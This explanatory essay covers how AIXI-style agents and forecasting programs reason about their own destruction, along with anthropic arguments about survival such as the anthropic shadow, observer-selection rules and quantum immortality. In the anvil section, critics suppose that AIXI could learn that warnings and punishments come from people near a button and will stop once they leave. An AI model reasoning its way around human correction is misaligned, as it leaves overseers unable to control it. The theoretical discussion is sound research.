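The theorem is informative when the agent has a nonzero chance of surviving forever, which requires the hazard to fade. For example, if the hazard is 1/4 on the first day, 1/9 on the second, 1/16 on the third and so on, the chance of surviving forever is 1/2. By a standard result in probability theory, the hazards along an endless history have a finite sum with probability 1, so they must shrink to 0. AIXI's estimate correctly goes to 0 as well.

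If this reasoning is correct, the limit theorem never describes an agent that has a positive chance of existing and whose estimate of its chance of death goes to zero while the danger stays the same. Martin and colleagues don't draw this inference from the theorem and its proof.

The case is different for an agent with a finite life. Suppose the server is faulty and AIXI has only two hypotheses, the faulty server and its safe twin. The twin's program is 10 bits longer, so the odds start at 1,024 to 1 in favor of the faulty server.

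| Days survived | Chance of lasting that long | Odds, faulty to twin | Estimated hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1,024 to 1 | 10.0% |
| 20 | 12% | 124 to 1 | 9.9% |
| 66 | 0.1% | about even | 4.9% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 1 to 37 | 0.3% |
| 132 | 0.0001% | 1 to 1,070 | 0.01% |

An agent that lasted 132 days on the faulty server would be almost certain it was safe, but it would still have a 10% chance of dying the next day. Only about one agent in a million lasts that long. Each day survived multiplies both the agent's odds that the server is faulty and its chance of getting that far by 0.9. In general, an agent in a risky environment has at most a one in R chance of living long enough for its odds on the true environment, against the safe twin, to fall by a factor of R.

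The starting weights matter more than the limit. The twin's program can't be much longer than the original, because a short routine can rescale any computable hypothesis. It may well be shorter, since a program for a server that never fails doesn't need to specify a 10% hazard. If it were 10 bits shorter, AIXI would estimate the hazard at about 0.01% on its first day, and no observation it could survive to make would raise the faulty server's weight relative to the twin's.

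The result also requires the safe twin to be among the agent's hypotheses. AIXI considers every program, so its hypotheses always include the safe twin of a computable environment. An agent that considered only hazards of 5% and 10% could never estimate a hazard below 5%, however long it survived.

### The cliff

In another example from Martin and colleagues, the agent stands near a cliff and can either step back or jump. Stepping back is always safe and produces the same percept every time, while jumping means certain death and no further percept. If rewards are positive, an agent that expects the jump to kill it always steps back.

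As long as the agent steps back from the cliff, it never runs a risk, so it learns nothing about the cliff from surviving. Suppose it starts with 30% on the hypothesis that the jump is fatal and 70% on the hypothesis that it is harmless, and expects no gain from jumping. Both hypotheses predict the same percepts for an agent that steps back, so after a thousand steps back the weights are still 30% and 70%.

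The agent's estimate of its probability of dying on the path it actually takes thus goes to 0, while its estimate for a path it avoids can stay high forever. As Martin and colleagues put it, AIXI learns that it will live forever but not necessarily that it is immortal. It would become sure that it is immortal only by taking risks and surviving them.

(A certain death raises a small technical problem. The safe twin divides each probability by the total, and for the jump the total is 0, so someone has to stipulate what the twin predicts. A fall that kills 99.9% of the time avoids this.)

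The example doesn't explain where the agent's 30% would come from. An agent that has never jumped has to base its estimate on its starting weights or on what it has seen happen to other things. Researchers have long disputed whether AIXI can learn about its own death from what happens to other things.

### The anvil

Critics of AIXI imagine it controlling a robot that is rewarded for doing science and allowed to design its own experiments. The robot drops an anvil on its own head to see what happens. The critics say AIXI would do this because it can't represent its own destruction. Its hypotheses are about streams of percepts, so it can predict what the stream will contain after the anvil lands but not whether the stream will continue.

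AIXI's hypotheses already include its own death, so the charge that they leave it out is false if taken literally. Some of the hypotheses are programs that stop producing output, and the weight of those programs is the missing probability, or measure loss.

The critics' second argument concerns how much weight such programs get. Suppose a program prints everything AIXI has seen so far and then stops when the anvil lands. Replacing the instruction to stop with a different one gives a program that is no longer than the original and fits the past equally well. Since AIXI has never experienced an end to its percepts, nothing in its history favours the program that stops.

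This shows that stopping needn't be the most probable hypothesis, but AIXI also gives weight to less probable ones. If the shortest program that stops at the anvil is 5 bits longer than the shortest one that continues, and all other programs are negligible, stopping has a probability of about 3%. If it is 20 bits longer, the probability is about one in a million. The argument therefore depends on this difference in length, which nobody has calculated and which varies with the programming language used to measure it.

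Some AIXI specialists reply that the difference between receiving no percept and receiving a blank one isn't important. AIXI can consider a program in which the camera goes black when the anvil lands, then stays black forever with a fixed reward. An agent that has watched anvils crush other cameras has good reason to expect this. The equivalence proved in 2016 partly supports the specialists, since a permanent blank has the same value as no percept, but only if the fixed reward is 0.

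If AIXI can represent its destruction as an endless blank, then measure loss is only part of the probability it assigns to being destroyed. It might correctly assign 99% to a permanently black screen after the anvil falls and have almost no measure loss. Someone who looked only at measure loss would wrongly conclude that AIXI assigned a low probability to its destruction.

Critics answer that AIXI still couldn't reason as people do. People see others die, recognise that they themselves are the same kind of thing, and conclude that an anvil dropped on them would kill them. AIXI models the world as a machine that supplies it with percepts, and doesn't model itself as part of that machine. It can learn that crushed robots stop moving and that its own camera would break, but the claim that its own calculations would stop isn't a prediction about percepts. AIXI is also uncomputable, while its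 hypotheses are computable, so no hypothesis contains an exact copy of it.

Defenders point out that an agent can learn a great deal about its body without this step. It can watch its own arm through its camera, and if it runs on several machines in different places, it can observe that when one breaks, it loses sight and control of that place. It still can't observe the loss of all its machines, as was the case for the market with copies in two cities. Defenders also compare AIXI with a small child, who doesn't understand death either, so adults use warnings and small punishments to keep the child out of danger. Critics doubt that this would work on AIXI, which might correctly learn that the punishments come from the people near the button and will stop when those people leave.

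The dispute seems to involve three separate charges. Measure loss answers the first, that AIXI's hypotheses leave out its death, but not the second, that AIXI would fail to connect its death with the right causes. To answer the second, the missing probability would have to be high when an anvil is overhead and low when it isn't, and none of the 2016 theorems on belief shows that AIXI learns this.

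The third objection is that AIXI can't foresee damage to its own thinking. Specialists reply that damage that makes the left arm move when AIXI chooses to move the right one is just another computable environment, which AIXI can model. This reply covers damage to AIXI's inputs and outputs, but AIXI's definition still assumes that its memory and its rule for choosing actions remain intact. Measure loss doesn't capture damage to these either, because a damaged agent may keep receiving percepts.

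### Agents that predict their own actions

One response to the second and third charges is to make AIXI predict its own actions as well as its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter examine this repair in their paper on embeddedness failures and call the resulting agent joint AIXI.

Standard AIXI takes its own actions as given. In Wyeth and Hutter's toy world, each percept is a reward of 0 or 1 that copies the last action. Standard AIXI assigns the whole sequence of percepts a probability that never falls below the copying rule's starting weight, which is a fixed positive number. For joint AIXI, the corresponding probability falls to 0 on some uncomputable worst-case sequences of actions. Wyeth and Hutter allow for such sequences because AIXI's own choices are harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, so none of those hypotheses is sure to describe its choices.

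Neither this paper nor the one from 2016 discusses death in joint AIXI, but the definitions suggest that probability can go missing in two places. In standard AIXI, the agent's rule always supplies the next action, so a program can fail only to deliver the next percept. In joint AIXI, a program can also stop just before the agent's action. On the death reading, the probability missing at that point would be the chance that the agent will not be there to act, which is closer to what the critics asked for.

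The second inference is that the rescaling that lets joint AIXI learn the copying world has a drawback. The rescaling makes the agent's probabilities for the next symbol add up to 1, which removes all measure loss. If measure loss is the estimated chance of death, this estimate becomes 0 in every situation, and the agent could represent its end only as an endless blank. Whether the rescaled agent would also learn worlds that involve chance is an open problem.

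Wyeth and Hutter prefer another design, reflective AIXI. Its hypotheses are programs that can consult an *oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about what other programs will do, including programs that consult the same oracle. These hypotheses can describe the agent's own behaviour, so it has no reason to treat its actions as if an opponent had picked them. A computer can approximate the oracle with guesses that eventually settle, although nobody can tell when they have.

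Meulemans and colleagues describe agents whose hypotheses are whole universes. These universes are also semimeasures, with any missing probability interpreted as the chance that the sequence ends. The guarantee that the agents' predictions converge on the truth again applies only in the limit of infinite time. Like the 2016 theorem, it therefore seems to provide no assurance for an agent under a constant hazard.

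Meulemans and colleagues prove that if simpler universes get more weight, an agent's beliefs about its own policy are never independent of its beliefs about its environment. This is because a program that uses one routine for both is shorter than a program with two unrelated routines. The result suggests an answer to the objection that AIXI can't see itself as one mind among many. A universe with a single rule for what anvils do to robots should be simpler than one that makes an exception for the robot doing the forecasting. But the theorem is about similarities in how agents behave, and Meulemans and colleagues don't apply it to what would destroy an agent.

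The same link can make unfounded fears worse. An ordinary Bayesian agent may believe that any departure from its habits would be disastrous, and since it never departs from them, it never finds out whether it is right. The agent at the cliff is in this position if the jump is harmless. An agent that predicts its own actions can also treat the departure itself as evidence that it lives in a bad universe. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any deterministic policy in any deterministic environment, there are beliefs under which that policy looks best and which the agent's experience never contradicts. For example, a program on a server could run its cooling fans at full speed for its whole life, certain that it would burn out in any universe where it slowed them down.

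Their theory also leaves the third charge largely unanswered. They set aside several aspects of embedded agency, including the possibility that the environment changes the agent's policy. For example, an overheating server may corrupt the program's memory for hours before it stops. During those hours the program still receives readings, so no probability is missing, but it no longer forecasts or chooses as it was designed to.

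## What survival shows about past and future danger

As the program on the server keeps running, the price of failure in its two-trader market falls. AIXI likewise becomes more confident of its safety with each danger it survives. But any forecaster that checks whether it still exists will find that it does, and some philosophers and risk researchers have concluded from this that it learns nothing by checking.

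### The argument that survival carries no information

Suppose the program has survived for 20 days. It began with even odds that its server was faulty, which would mean a hazard of 10% a day. The argument against lowering those odds has four steps:

1. A destroyed forecaster observes nothing.
2. So if the program observes anything on day 20, it observes that it has survived, whether the server is sound or faulty.
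3. An observation favours one hypothesis over another only if it is more likely under the first.
4. So observing its survival gives the program no reason to favour either hypothesis.

The first step is true by definition and the third is a standard principle of statistics, but the fourth step misapplies the second. If the program observes anything on day 20, the probability that it observes its own survival is 100% on either kind of server. But the probability that it is still running on day 20 is 100% on a sound server and 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, on a faulty one. The program's presence on day 20 is therefore evidence that the server is sound, and the argument leaves it out.

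Fishing is the usual analogy for leaving survival out of the evidence. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Thomas (2024) describes Sarah, who fishes in a pond using a net with six-inch holes and catches only fish longer than six inches. Her catch tells her little about smaller fish, because the net could not have caught any.

Thomas then changes one detail by supposing that someone designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, and that Sarah knows this. The six-inch holes are now good evidence that the pond has no small fish. She could not have caught a small fish in either version, so that fact alone can't make her catch uninformative. Her evidence about the pond depends on whether the size of the holes is connected to the size of the fish. The program's presence on day 20 is connected to the state of its server, so its case is more like the second version.

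### The firing squad

The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a squad of expert marksmen. They all fire, and the prisoner survives. Most people in this position would suspect that the marksmen meant to miss.

Suppose the prisoner had put the chance of a plot to spare them at one in a thousand, and the chance that the whole squad would miss by accident at one in a million. By Bayes' rule, the odds are now about 1,000 to 1 in favour of a plot. But if survival is not evidence either way, the prisoner should still put the chance of a plot at one in a thousand.

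The philosopher Elliott Sober accepted this consequence in *The Design Argument*. Sober argued that finding the laws of physics suited to life is no evidence of a designer, because we could not have observed laws that rule out life. Sober defended the same reasoning for the prisoner. A bystander could have seen the prisoner die, and so can infer a plot from the prisoner's survival, but the prisoner can't make that inference. The two could therefore share everything they know and still disagree about the odds of a plot by a factor of a million.

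In *Firing squads and fine-tuning*, Weisberg replied that this view rejects plainly correct inferences in ordinary cases, and traced the mistake to a confusion about what an agent should treat as background information. Before the shots, the prisoner could already say how likely survival was with a plot and without one. Bayes' rule uses only those two probabilities and the initial probability of a plot, and the shots don't change any of them.

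The program on the server is in the same position, because it made a forecast before it faced the danger. The laws of physics are a harder case, because no observer existed beforehand to make a forecast.

### Dying slowly

Another argument for ordinary updating doesn't depend on intuitions about firing squads. A traveller takes one of two roads through a wood, knowing that someone may have tampered with one of them. The traveller gets through without trouble and concludes that if either road was tampered with, it was the other one. This conclusion is clearly right if the tampering was a roadblock or a coat of pink paint. The question is whether it is still right if the tampering was a bomb.

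Suppose the traveller sets out at 8:00, would reach any bomb at 10:00 and leaves the wood at noon. Suppose also that the bomb takes a few moments to kill. Just after 10:00, a traveller on the mined road would still be alive and would know about the bomb. Survivors at that moment could therefore have observed either a bomb or a clear road, so a traveller who finds the road clear should update in the ordinary way. This traveller learns nothing more about the roads before noon, so the probabilities they assign at noon should be the same as just after 10:00.

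Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to say that the right probability depends on how quickly the victim would have died. For example, a sensor on the server might show the temperature passing the point of no return a second before the processor burned out. On that view, of two otherwise identical programs, only the one with the sensor could learn from its survival. It is hard to see why the sensor should matter on days when nothing overheats.

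The argument also applies to dangers that predate the forecaster. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet officer Vasily Arkhipov prevented his submarine from firing a nuclear torpedo. If it had fired and started a war, many people would have been alive the next day and known about it. The people who saw no war on 28 October could therefore treat that as ordinary evidence about the danger. Someone born in 1980 can talk to them. Robert Aumann proved that rational people who start with the same prior beliefs and know each other's current probabilities can't disagree, so the younger person should draw the same conclusion.

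This reasoning assumes that the forecaster has no copies and knows which observer it is. Cases with copies need further rules. The reasoning also doesn't determine the starting probabilities. A program that began 99% sure that its server was faulty would still be 92% sure after surviving for 20 days.

### Counting a thousand forecasters

Suppose 1,000 programs run on separate servers, of which 500 are sound and 500 are faulty. After 20 days, all 500 programs on sound servers are still running, along with about 61 of those on faulty ones. About 10.8% of the survivors are therefore on faulty servers. Bayes' rule gives each survivor this same probability of being on a faulty server, so the survivors are calibrated as a group. If they had not updated on their survival, each would still assign a probability of 50%.

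The survivors' forecasts for the next day are also calibrated. Each of the 561 programs puts its chance of failing at 1.1%, which implies about 6 failures in total, and about 6 of the 61 programs on faulty servers will fail. If the programs still assigned even odds to being on a faulty server, their forecasts would imply 28 failures.

The 1.1% estimate is much too low for the 61, whose hazard is 10%, and too high for the 500 on sound servers, whose hazard is 0. These errors cancel out across the group. All 561 have the same record of 20 days without a failure, so none of them can tell which kind of server it is on.

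This method's forecasts were calibrated even when the programs that failed are included. On the first day, each of the 1,000 programs forecast a 5% chance that it would fail, and about 50 did.

Refusing to update on survival can also be fatal. Suppose each program has a spare server and knows that one of its two servers is sound and the other faulty, but not which is which. After 20 days, each surviving program can stay or switch. A program that has learned nothing from its survival should be indifferent. If all the survivors stay, about 507 of the original 1,000 programs will still be running 20 days later. If they all switch, only about 122 will be. Someone could reply that this is a fact about good decisions and not about belief, but they would then need one set of probabilities to state and another to act on.

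### Choosing a survivor to study

Sometimes survival provides no information about danger. In another of Thomas's examples, David looks for ten people aged 100 or more who eat a Mediterranean diet. None of them has had a fatal heart attack, but this is no evidence that the diet is healthy, because David would probably have found ten such people even if it were quite unhealthy. If he had instead chosen ten young people on the diet at random and they had all lived to 100, that would be good evidence.

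Suppose a batch of 1,000 servers is equally likely to be all sound or all faulty. After 20 days, an engineer asks for any server that is still running and gets number 437. Even a faulty batch would have about 122 servers still running, so the engineer would have been given one either way and learns nothing about whether the batch is faulty.

Program 437 starts with even odds that its batch is faulty. Survival is 8.2 times as likely in a sound batch, so when the program knows only that it has survived, it puts the probability of a faulty batch at 10.8%. It then learns that the engineer picked it at random from the survivors. A survivor's chance of being picked is 1 in 1,000 in a sound batch and about 1 in 122 in a faulty one, which is 8.2 times as high. This cancels out the evidence from survival and returns the program to even odds. Unlike Sober's prisoner and bystander, the program and the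 engineer agree once they have the same information.

### The anthropic shadow

The most influential argument against treating survival as evidence of safety comes from *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010). The paper argues that the geological record makes the worst natural disasters look rarer than they are, because observers exist only where no past disaster killed off their ancestors. It uses the term *anthropic shadow* for the range of events that observers could not find in their own past.

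Let P be the probability of a disaster in a given period, and Q the probability that humanity survives if it happens. Given that humanity still exists, the probability that the disaster happened is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

"Anthropic Shadow", a paper by Milan Ćirković and co-authors, uses the example of an eruption on the scale of Toba, a volcano in Sumatra whose eruption 74,000 years ago may have reduced the human population to about 1,000. Suppose that the probability of such an eruption is 50% per million years and that humanity has a 10% chance of surviving one. Of 1,000 planets like Earth, 500 would have no eruption in a million years, and 50 of the other 500 would survive one. Only 50 of the 550 surviving planets, or 9.1%, would have an eruption in their past. The true probability of 50% is therefore 5.5 times as high as the estimate from the survivors' record.

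This factor grows without limit as Q approaches 0. For events that would certainly kill everyone, "Anthropic Shadow" says we should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

Ćirković and colleagues apply this to a well-known argument about particle accelerators. In 1983 the physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees considered whether an experiment could trigger a collapse of the vacuum, which would destroy the Earth. They found the danger negligible, because cosmic rays have produced more energetic collisions than accelerators do for about 4.5 billion years, and the Earth and Moon are still here. Ćirković and colleagues object that survival is the only outcome anyone could have observed.

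"Anthropic Shadow: Observation Selection Effects and Human Extinction Risks" says the shadow affects estimates of a danger if the danger could have destroyed our species or its ancestors, is uncertain enough, and has a frequency we know mostly from records on Earth. Supervolcanoes fit this description best, and the paper also lists asteroid impacts, nearby exploding stars and very strong solar flares.

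### Two effects that cancel

Thomas accepts the formula but says that the factor of 5.5 applies to a different problem from the one forecasters face. If we already knew that P was 1/2, we should expect survivors to find eruptions in only 1/11 of past periods. But a forecaster doesn't know P and has to estimate it from the record.

Suppose the record covers 11 periods and contains one eruption, which wasn't fatal. Q is still 0.1. The table compares the two values of P by applying Thomas's analysis to these numbers.

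| Evidence | Probability if P = 1/11 | Probability if P = 1/2 | What it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fatal eruption in 11 periods | 39% | 0.14% | the lower rate, by 280 to 1 |
| One eruption, given that none was fatal | 9.9% | 39% | the higher rate, by 3.9 to 1 |
| Both together | 3.9% | 0.054% | the lower rate, by 72 to 1 |

The second row contains the anthropic shadow. Among planets that have survived, one eruption in 11 periods suggests that the true rate is well above 1/11. But survival itself is much stronger evidence for a low rate. Together, the evidence favours the observed rate. Thomas argues that leaving out the first row is a form of base-rate neglect.

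The general formula shows why the two effects cancel. The probability of k eruptions in n periods, with humanity surviving them all, is

C(n, k) × Pᵏ × (1 − P)ⁿ⁻ᵏ × Qᵏ,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k periods out of n. The risk of death enters only through Qᵏ, which doesn't depend on P. If Q is known, the value of P that best fits the record is therefore k/n, exactly as it would be for harmless eruptions. Ćirković and colleagues give the same formula (in different symbols) in a more general version of their model, but they don't draw this conclusion from it.

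Thomas tests the result with an observer who was never in danger. Jill lives on Mars, where there are no eruptions, and knows everything about Earth's history that Jack, an Earthling, knows. Unlike Jack, she could have observed a fatal eruption on Earth, but they have the same evidence about eruptions. Their knowledge differs only in that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill. That seems to have no bearing on volcanoes, so if Jill should trust the observed frequency of eruptions, Jack should too.

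The same criticism applies to later attempts to correct for the shadow. In 2019, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall estimated the natural risk of human extinction from the roughly 200,000 years that our species has existed. Surviving that long is about a million times more likely if the yearly risk is one in 100 million than if it is 7 in 100,000. They worried that this record might be uninformative if a species needs about that long to produce anyone who can study its past. Thomas replies that if humans did need that long, their survival to that point is itself evidence of a low risk.

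Tegmark and Bostrom tried to avoid the problem in 2005 by using the age of the Earth. If cosmic disasters often wiped out whole regions of space, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late. They concluded, at 95% confidence, that such disasters happen on average less than once every 2.5 billion years. Thomas gets a stronger limit of 4.5 billion years using only the fact that no such disaster has happened here since the Big Bang, 13.7 billion years ago.

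Thomas holds that survival is evidence even when Q is 0. If a coin lands tails 1,000 times in a row, heads is probably rare, whether or not it would have been fatal. The cosmic-ray argument therefore seems to withstand this objection.

### How the shadow could return

Anyone defending the anthropic shadow needs a reason to exclude the first row of the table. They could treat their own existence as certain, but by the same reasoning the prisoner has no evidence of a plot.

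A more plausible reason is that a great many planets may have life. Some would then survive 11 periods whether P was 1/11 or 1/2, so the existence of survivors would not favour either value. If Jack also treats himself as a random observer from the planets that have survived exactly 11 periods, only the second row remains and the shadow returns.

It is unclear why an observer in period 11 should compare himself only with others at the same point in history. If he also counts those who lived earlier, on planets that later died, being as late as period 11 again favours a low rate. The rule is also hard to apply outside a simple model, because "the same point in history" could mean the same age of the planet, of life or of language. Bostrom himself argued in *Anthropic Bias* that scientifically respectable conclusions of this kind shouldn't depend much on which observers one counts.

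Thomas's argument also relies on a contested principle. It assumes that in normal situations people should match their confidence in an outcome to its known chance, even when the outcome affects how many people will exist. On some theories of self-locating belief, people should do this only before they learn who they are. Thomas thinks it is unreasonable for ordinary judgements about chance to depend on this dispute.

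### From past danger to future danger

Even if survival lowers the estimate of past danger, future dangers may be different. Suppose a forecaster starts with even odds on two theories of the Cold War. The chance that the war ends in human extinction is 99% under one theory and 10% under the other. (Both figures are invented.) Before the war begins, the forecaster puts the chance of extinction at 54.5%. After surviving, it should put only 1.1% on the more pessimistic theory, and 11% on extinction in a second cold war of the same kind. Surviving the Cold War is very weak evidence about the danger from an engineered virus, which has different causes.

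Surviving a danger can also leave the survivor weaker. A discussion of *A Pin and a Balloon* on the forum LessWrong compares a tank with a plane. The tank has survived a dozen battles because every shot happened to miss, so it is as sound as any other tank. The plane can still fly with holes in it, but it can't land. A server that has run for 20 days while slowly leaking coolant is like the plane. Its record is evidence that it was safe last week, but it may have little coolant left.

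### Near misses

A record of survival can contain more than the fact that nothing fatal happened. Suppose the server has run for 100 days and an overheating alarm sounded on some of them. Each alarm could have been the start of a fatal failure.

The general model of Ćirković and colleagues starts by treating every frequency of disasters as equally likely, and every chance that a disaster is fatal as equally likely too. Applied to the server, with at most one alarm a day, their formula gives these estimates:

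| Alarms in 100 days | Chance of an alarm tomorrow | Chance that an alarm is fatal | Chance of destruction tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 50% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 10.8% | 8.3% | 0.9% |
| 50 | 50% | 1.9% | 1.0% |

Frequent alarms barely raise the estimated danger, because every alarm the server survives is also evidence that alarms are seldom fatal. The result changes if the program has separate evidence of how dangerous an alarm is. If workshop tests show that half of all such episodes destroy a server, then after ten alarms the chance of destruction tomorrow is about 5.4%. The program had only about a one in a thousand chance of surviving all ten, but this is no reason to lower the estimate, because once the program knows how many alarms there were and how often they are fatal, its survival adds no information about how often they occur.

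### The fate of others

Even where survival is valid evidence of low danger, it is weak evidence. A server with a daily hazard of 1% has an 82% chance of lasting 20 days, and one with a hazard of 0.1% has a 98% chance. Lasting 20 days therefore favours the lower hazard by only 1.2 to 1. Among 1,000 similar servers, the higher hazard would cause about 182 failures in that time and the lower one about 20, so their records would clearly show which hazard was right.

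Humanity has no neighbours with comparable records, but Ćirković and colleagues suggest several substitutes. Astronomers can estimate how often stars explode by watching other galaxies. They can also survey nearby stars to estimate how likely one is to pass close enough to disturb the Earth's orbit, which the Earth's history alone could not show. The Moon's craters last much longer than the Earth's, but scientists can't date many of them precisely, and most of the large ones formed during an unusually violent period about 4 billion years ago.

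Records of other machines are only useful if they include the ones that failed. If the program collects logs only from neighbouring servers that still respond, it will find that no server has ever been destroyed. This is the same mistake David made with the centenarians, and collecting more logs from surviving servers won't correct it.

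## Copies and counterparts in other possible worlds

The case for treating survival as ordinary evidence assumed that the forecaster has no copies and knows which observer it is. But programs are easy to copy. Suppose an engineer loads the forecasting program, memories included, onto two servers, A and B. Tonight the engineer will toss a fair coin and destroy server B if the coin lands heads. If it lands tails, both will keep running. Both copies know the plan and have received the same data, so neither can tell which server it is on.

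### Three meanings of "other worlds"

A copy that thinks about its own end may consider "worlds" in which it survives and others in which it doesn't. "World" can mean at least three things here.

A logical inductor's *plausible worlds* are the assignments of true and false that are consistent with the facts established so far. The market uses them to calculate how much traders could lose. A claim's price is not the fraction of these worlds in which it is true.

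A world can also be a way things might have gone. The coin will land heads or tails, but not both, so the price of a ticket is an ordinary probability, and a ticket on "server B stops tonight" is worth 0.50. The forecaster might also never have existed. If the engineer's budget had a 30% chance of falling through last month, a fair price at the time for a ticket on "nobody builds the program" was 0.30. Once the program is running and its list of facts includes that it is running, the price falls towards 0.

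A forecasting program has trouble with questions like "would the data centre have burned down if nobody had built me?" A logical inductor's conditional prices carry no guarantee here, because the condition is already known to be false. The program would have to use prices from before its list of facts included its own construction, or records of data centres that never ran such a program.

Finally, the other worlds can be real places that contain copies of the program. If the coin lands tails, the copies on servers A and B will both exist tomorrow. A ticket on "the program is running on B tomorrow" has an ordinary price of 0.50. A ticket on "I am the copy on B" is different, because even a complete description of both servers would not settle which copy "I" refers to.

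### The problem of "I"

Each copy's market can price any claim about the two servers. "The program stops on A tonight" is worth 0, "the program stops on B tonight" is worth 0.50, and "the program stops on both" is worth 0. The price of "I stop tonight" also depends on how likely the copy thinks it is to be on B. If it gives that probability b, the price is b/2, which can be anything from 0 to 0.50 and is 0.25 if the copy thinks both locations are equally likely.

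The number b is a *self-locating belief*, a belief about which of several observers or copies one is, or which moment it is. Philosophers describe what such a belief is about as a *centred world*, a possible world with a particular person, place or time marked in it.

Adlam (2024), in *Against Self-Location*, distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty about location. Someone who wakes up without a clock doesn't know what time it is, but in each possible course of the night, they woke at exactly one time. They can therefore use facts about human sleep to guess the time, and Adlam calls their uncertainty *superficially* self-locating. Self-locating uncertainty is *pure* if everyone the person might be exists in the same world and has the same experiences. In an example from the philosopher Adam Elga, a man who believes he is Dr Evil receives a credible message that someone has made a perfect duplicate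 of Dr Evil. Learning more about the copying would not let him work out which of the two he is.

An internal market could include the claim "this server is B". Once each copy reads its server's serial number, the two lists of facts will settle the claim in opposite ways. Until then the lists are identical, and since a market's prices depend only on its list, both copies post the same price b. A ticket bought at that price gains 1 − b on one server and loses b on the other. The logical induction criterion doesn't determine b, since it never fixes the prices on a single day. (This follows from the definitions, but nobody seems to have published it.)

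### Three rules for the morning after

The next morning, before reading its serial number, a copy that is still running asks how likely it is that the coin landed heads. There are three well-known rules for answering.

- The *self-sampling assumption* (SSA) tells observers to keep the ordinary probability of each possible world. Within each world, they should reason as if someone had picked them at random from the observers who actually exist there and belong to some *reference class*, such as all humans.
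- The *self-indication assumption* (SIA) tells observers to reason as if someone had picked them at random from all the observers who might exist, for all they know. Worlds with more observers in their position therefore become more probable.
- *Full non-indexical conditioning* (FNC) tells them to ignore which observer they are and update on the fact that someone exists with exactly their memories.

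The first two definitions follow Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*. The third rule comes from Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*. (Neal uses "SIA" only for the extra weight given to worlds with more observers, and adds it to SSA. The combination gives the same results as Armstrong's SIA.)

Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), a copy multiplies the ordinary probability of each result by the share of the reference class that is in its position. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), it multiplies by the number of observers in its position. Under full non-indexical conditioning (FNC), it multiplies by the chance that at least one observer has its exact memories.

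| Rule | Heads | Tails | Probability of heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSA, counting every copy that ever ran | ½ × ½ | ½ × 1 | 33% |
| SSA, counting only copies running this morning | ½ × 1 | ½ × 1 | 50% |
| SIA | ½ × 1 | ½ × 2 | 33% |
| FNC, if the copies' memories are identical | ½ × 1 | ½ × 1 | 50% |
| FNC, if each copy has recorded ten random bits | ½ × 1/1,024 | ½ × almost 2/1,024 | 33% |

Under SSA, the answer depends on whether the reference class includes a copy that no longer exists, and it can also depend on whether the missing copy died or was never made. If the engineer had waited for the coin toss and made the second copy only on tails, the first row would also give 50%. SIA gives 33% in both versions.

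Suppose the copy now learns from its serial number that it is on A. Under SIA, the probability of heads becomes 50%. Under SSA with the narrower reference class, it rises to 67%, because a copy running this morning was certain to be on A after heads but had only a 50% chance of being there after tails. This is hard to accept, because server A was never in danger and a copy that had known its location all along would have stayed at 50%.

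Neal illustrates an awkward consequence of SIA with Bostrom's "presumptuous philosopher", who compares a theory with ten trillion intelligent species in the universe to an equally plausible one with only ten. Under SIA the philosopher should be a trillion times more confident in the first theory, and almost no experiment could change their mind. SSA instead leads to the *Doomsday Argument*, according to which we should expect extinction sooner than the ordinary evidence suggests, because being roughly the 60 billionth human is more likely if there will only ever be a few hundred billion humans than if there will be hundreds of trillions.

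Full non-indexical conditioning (FNC) does not require choosing a reference class, and it usually agrees with the self-indication assumption (SIA). Neal limits it to universes that are unlikely to contain two observers with exactly the same memories. That limit is reasonable for people, but engineers can make identical copies of a program at will. A copy's probability then depends on trivial details. It is 50% if the copy has no random data and 40% if it has seen a single random bit, whether that bit is 0 or 1. Before looking at the bit, the copy would already know that its probability was about to fall to 40%, so it would have good reason to lower it immediately.

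### The quantum suicide argument

Some people have used copies to argue that an observer should be certain of surviving. The argument comes from a thought experiment called *quantum suicide*, which the physicist Max Tegmark popularised in 1998. In the version told by Turchin (2018), in *Forever and Again*, a quantum event has an even chance of setting off a bomb next to an observer. Suppose instead that a quantum device has an even chance of destroying the only server that runs the forecasting program. The argument then goes as follows:

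1. According to the *many-worlds interpretation* of quantum mechanics, both outcomes happen, each in its own branch of reality.
2. In one branch the device destroys the program before it can notice anything, and in the other branch the program keeps running.
3. A destroyed program observes nothing.
4. The program in the surviving branch is a genuine continuation of the original.
5. An observer should expect whatever its continuations will observe.
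6. So the program should be certain that it will observe its own survival.

The same reasoning applies however often the device runs, which leads to the idea of *quantum immortality*. Turchin defines immortality as having no last moment, so that every moment of an observer's experience has a successor somewhere. The argument doesn't require quantum mechanics, because an infinite universe might also contain an exact copy of the observer that survives. It needs only a large enough world and a theory of identity on which such a copy counts as a continuation of the observer. Turchin says the idea never justifies suicide and is one of the strongest arguments against it, because the person would probably survive with terrible injuries.

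### The weight of the surviving branches

In the many-worlds interpretation, branches can have different weights. A formula called the *Born rule* gives these weights, which match the frequencies that physicists observe in experiments. If the device runs once a day for ten days, the branches in which the program survives have a total weight of 1/1,024. The argument reaches certainty of survival by dropping all other branches and scaling this total up to 100%.

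*The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* recounts that the philosopher David Papineau calls this step "premature renormalisation". The same calculation turns a risky environment into AIXI's safe twin. If 1,024 programs each faced its own device for ten days, an engineer should expect to find about one still running. If every program had forecast that its server would survive, about 1,023 of the forecasts would have been wrong.

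Turchin replies that some preferences don't depend on the weight of the surviving branches, but this concerns what an observer should want and gives no reason to expect the server to survive. Turchin also replies that if a mind is simple enough, different histories could lead to the same state of mind, and these histories might merge and restore some of the lost weight. This relies on a speculative view of how minds persist.

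### Slow deaths and bare existence

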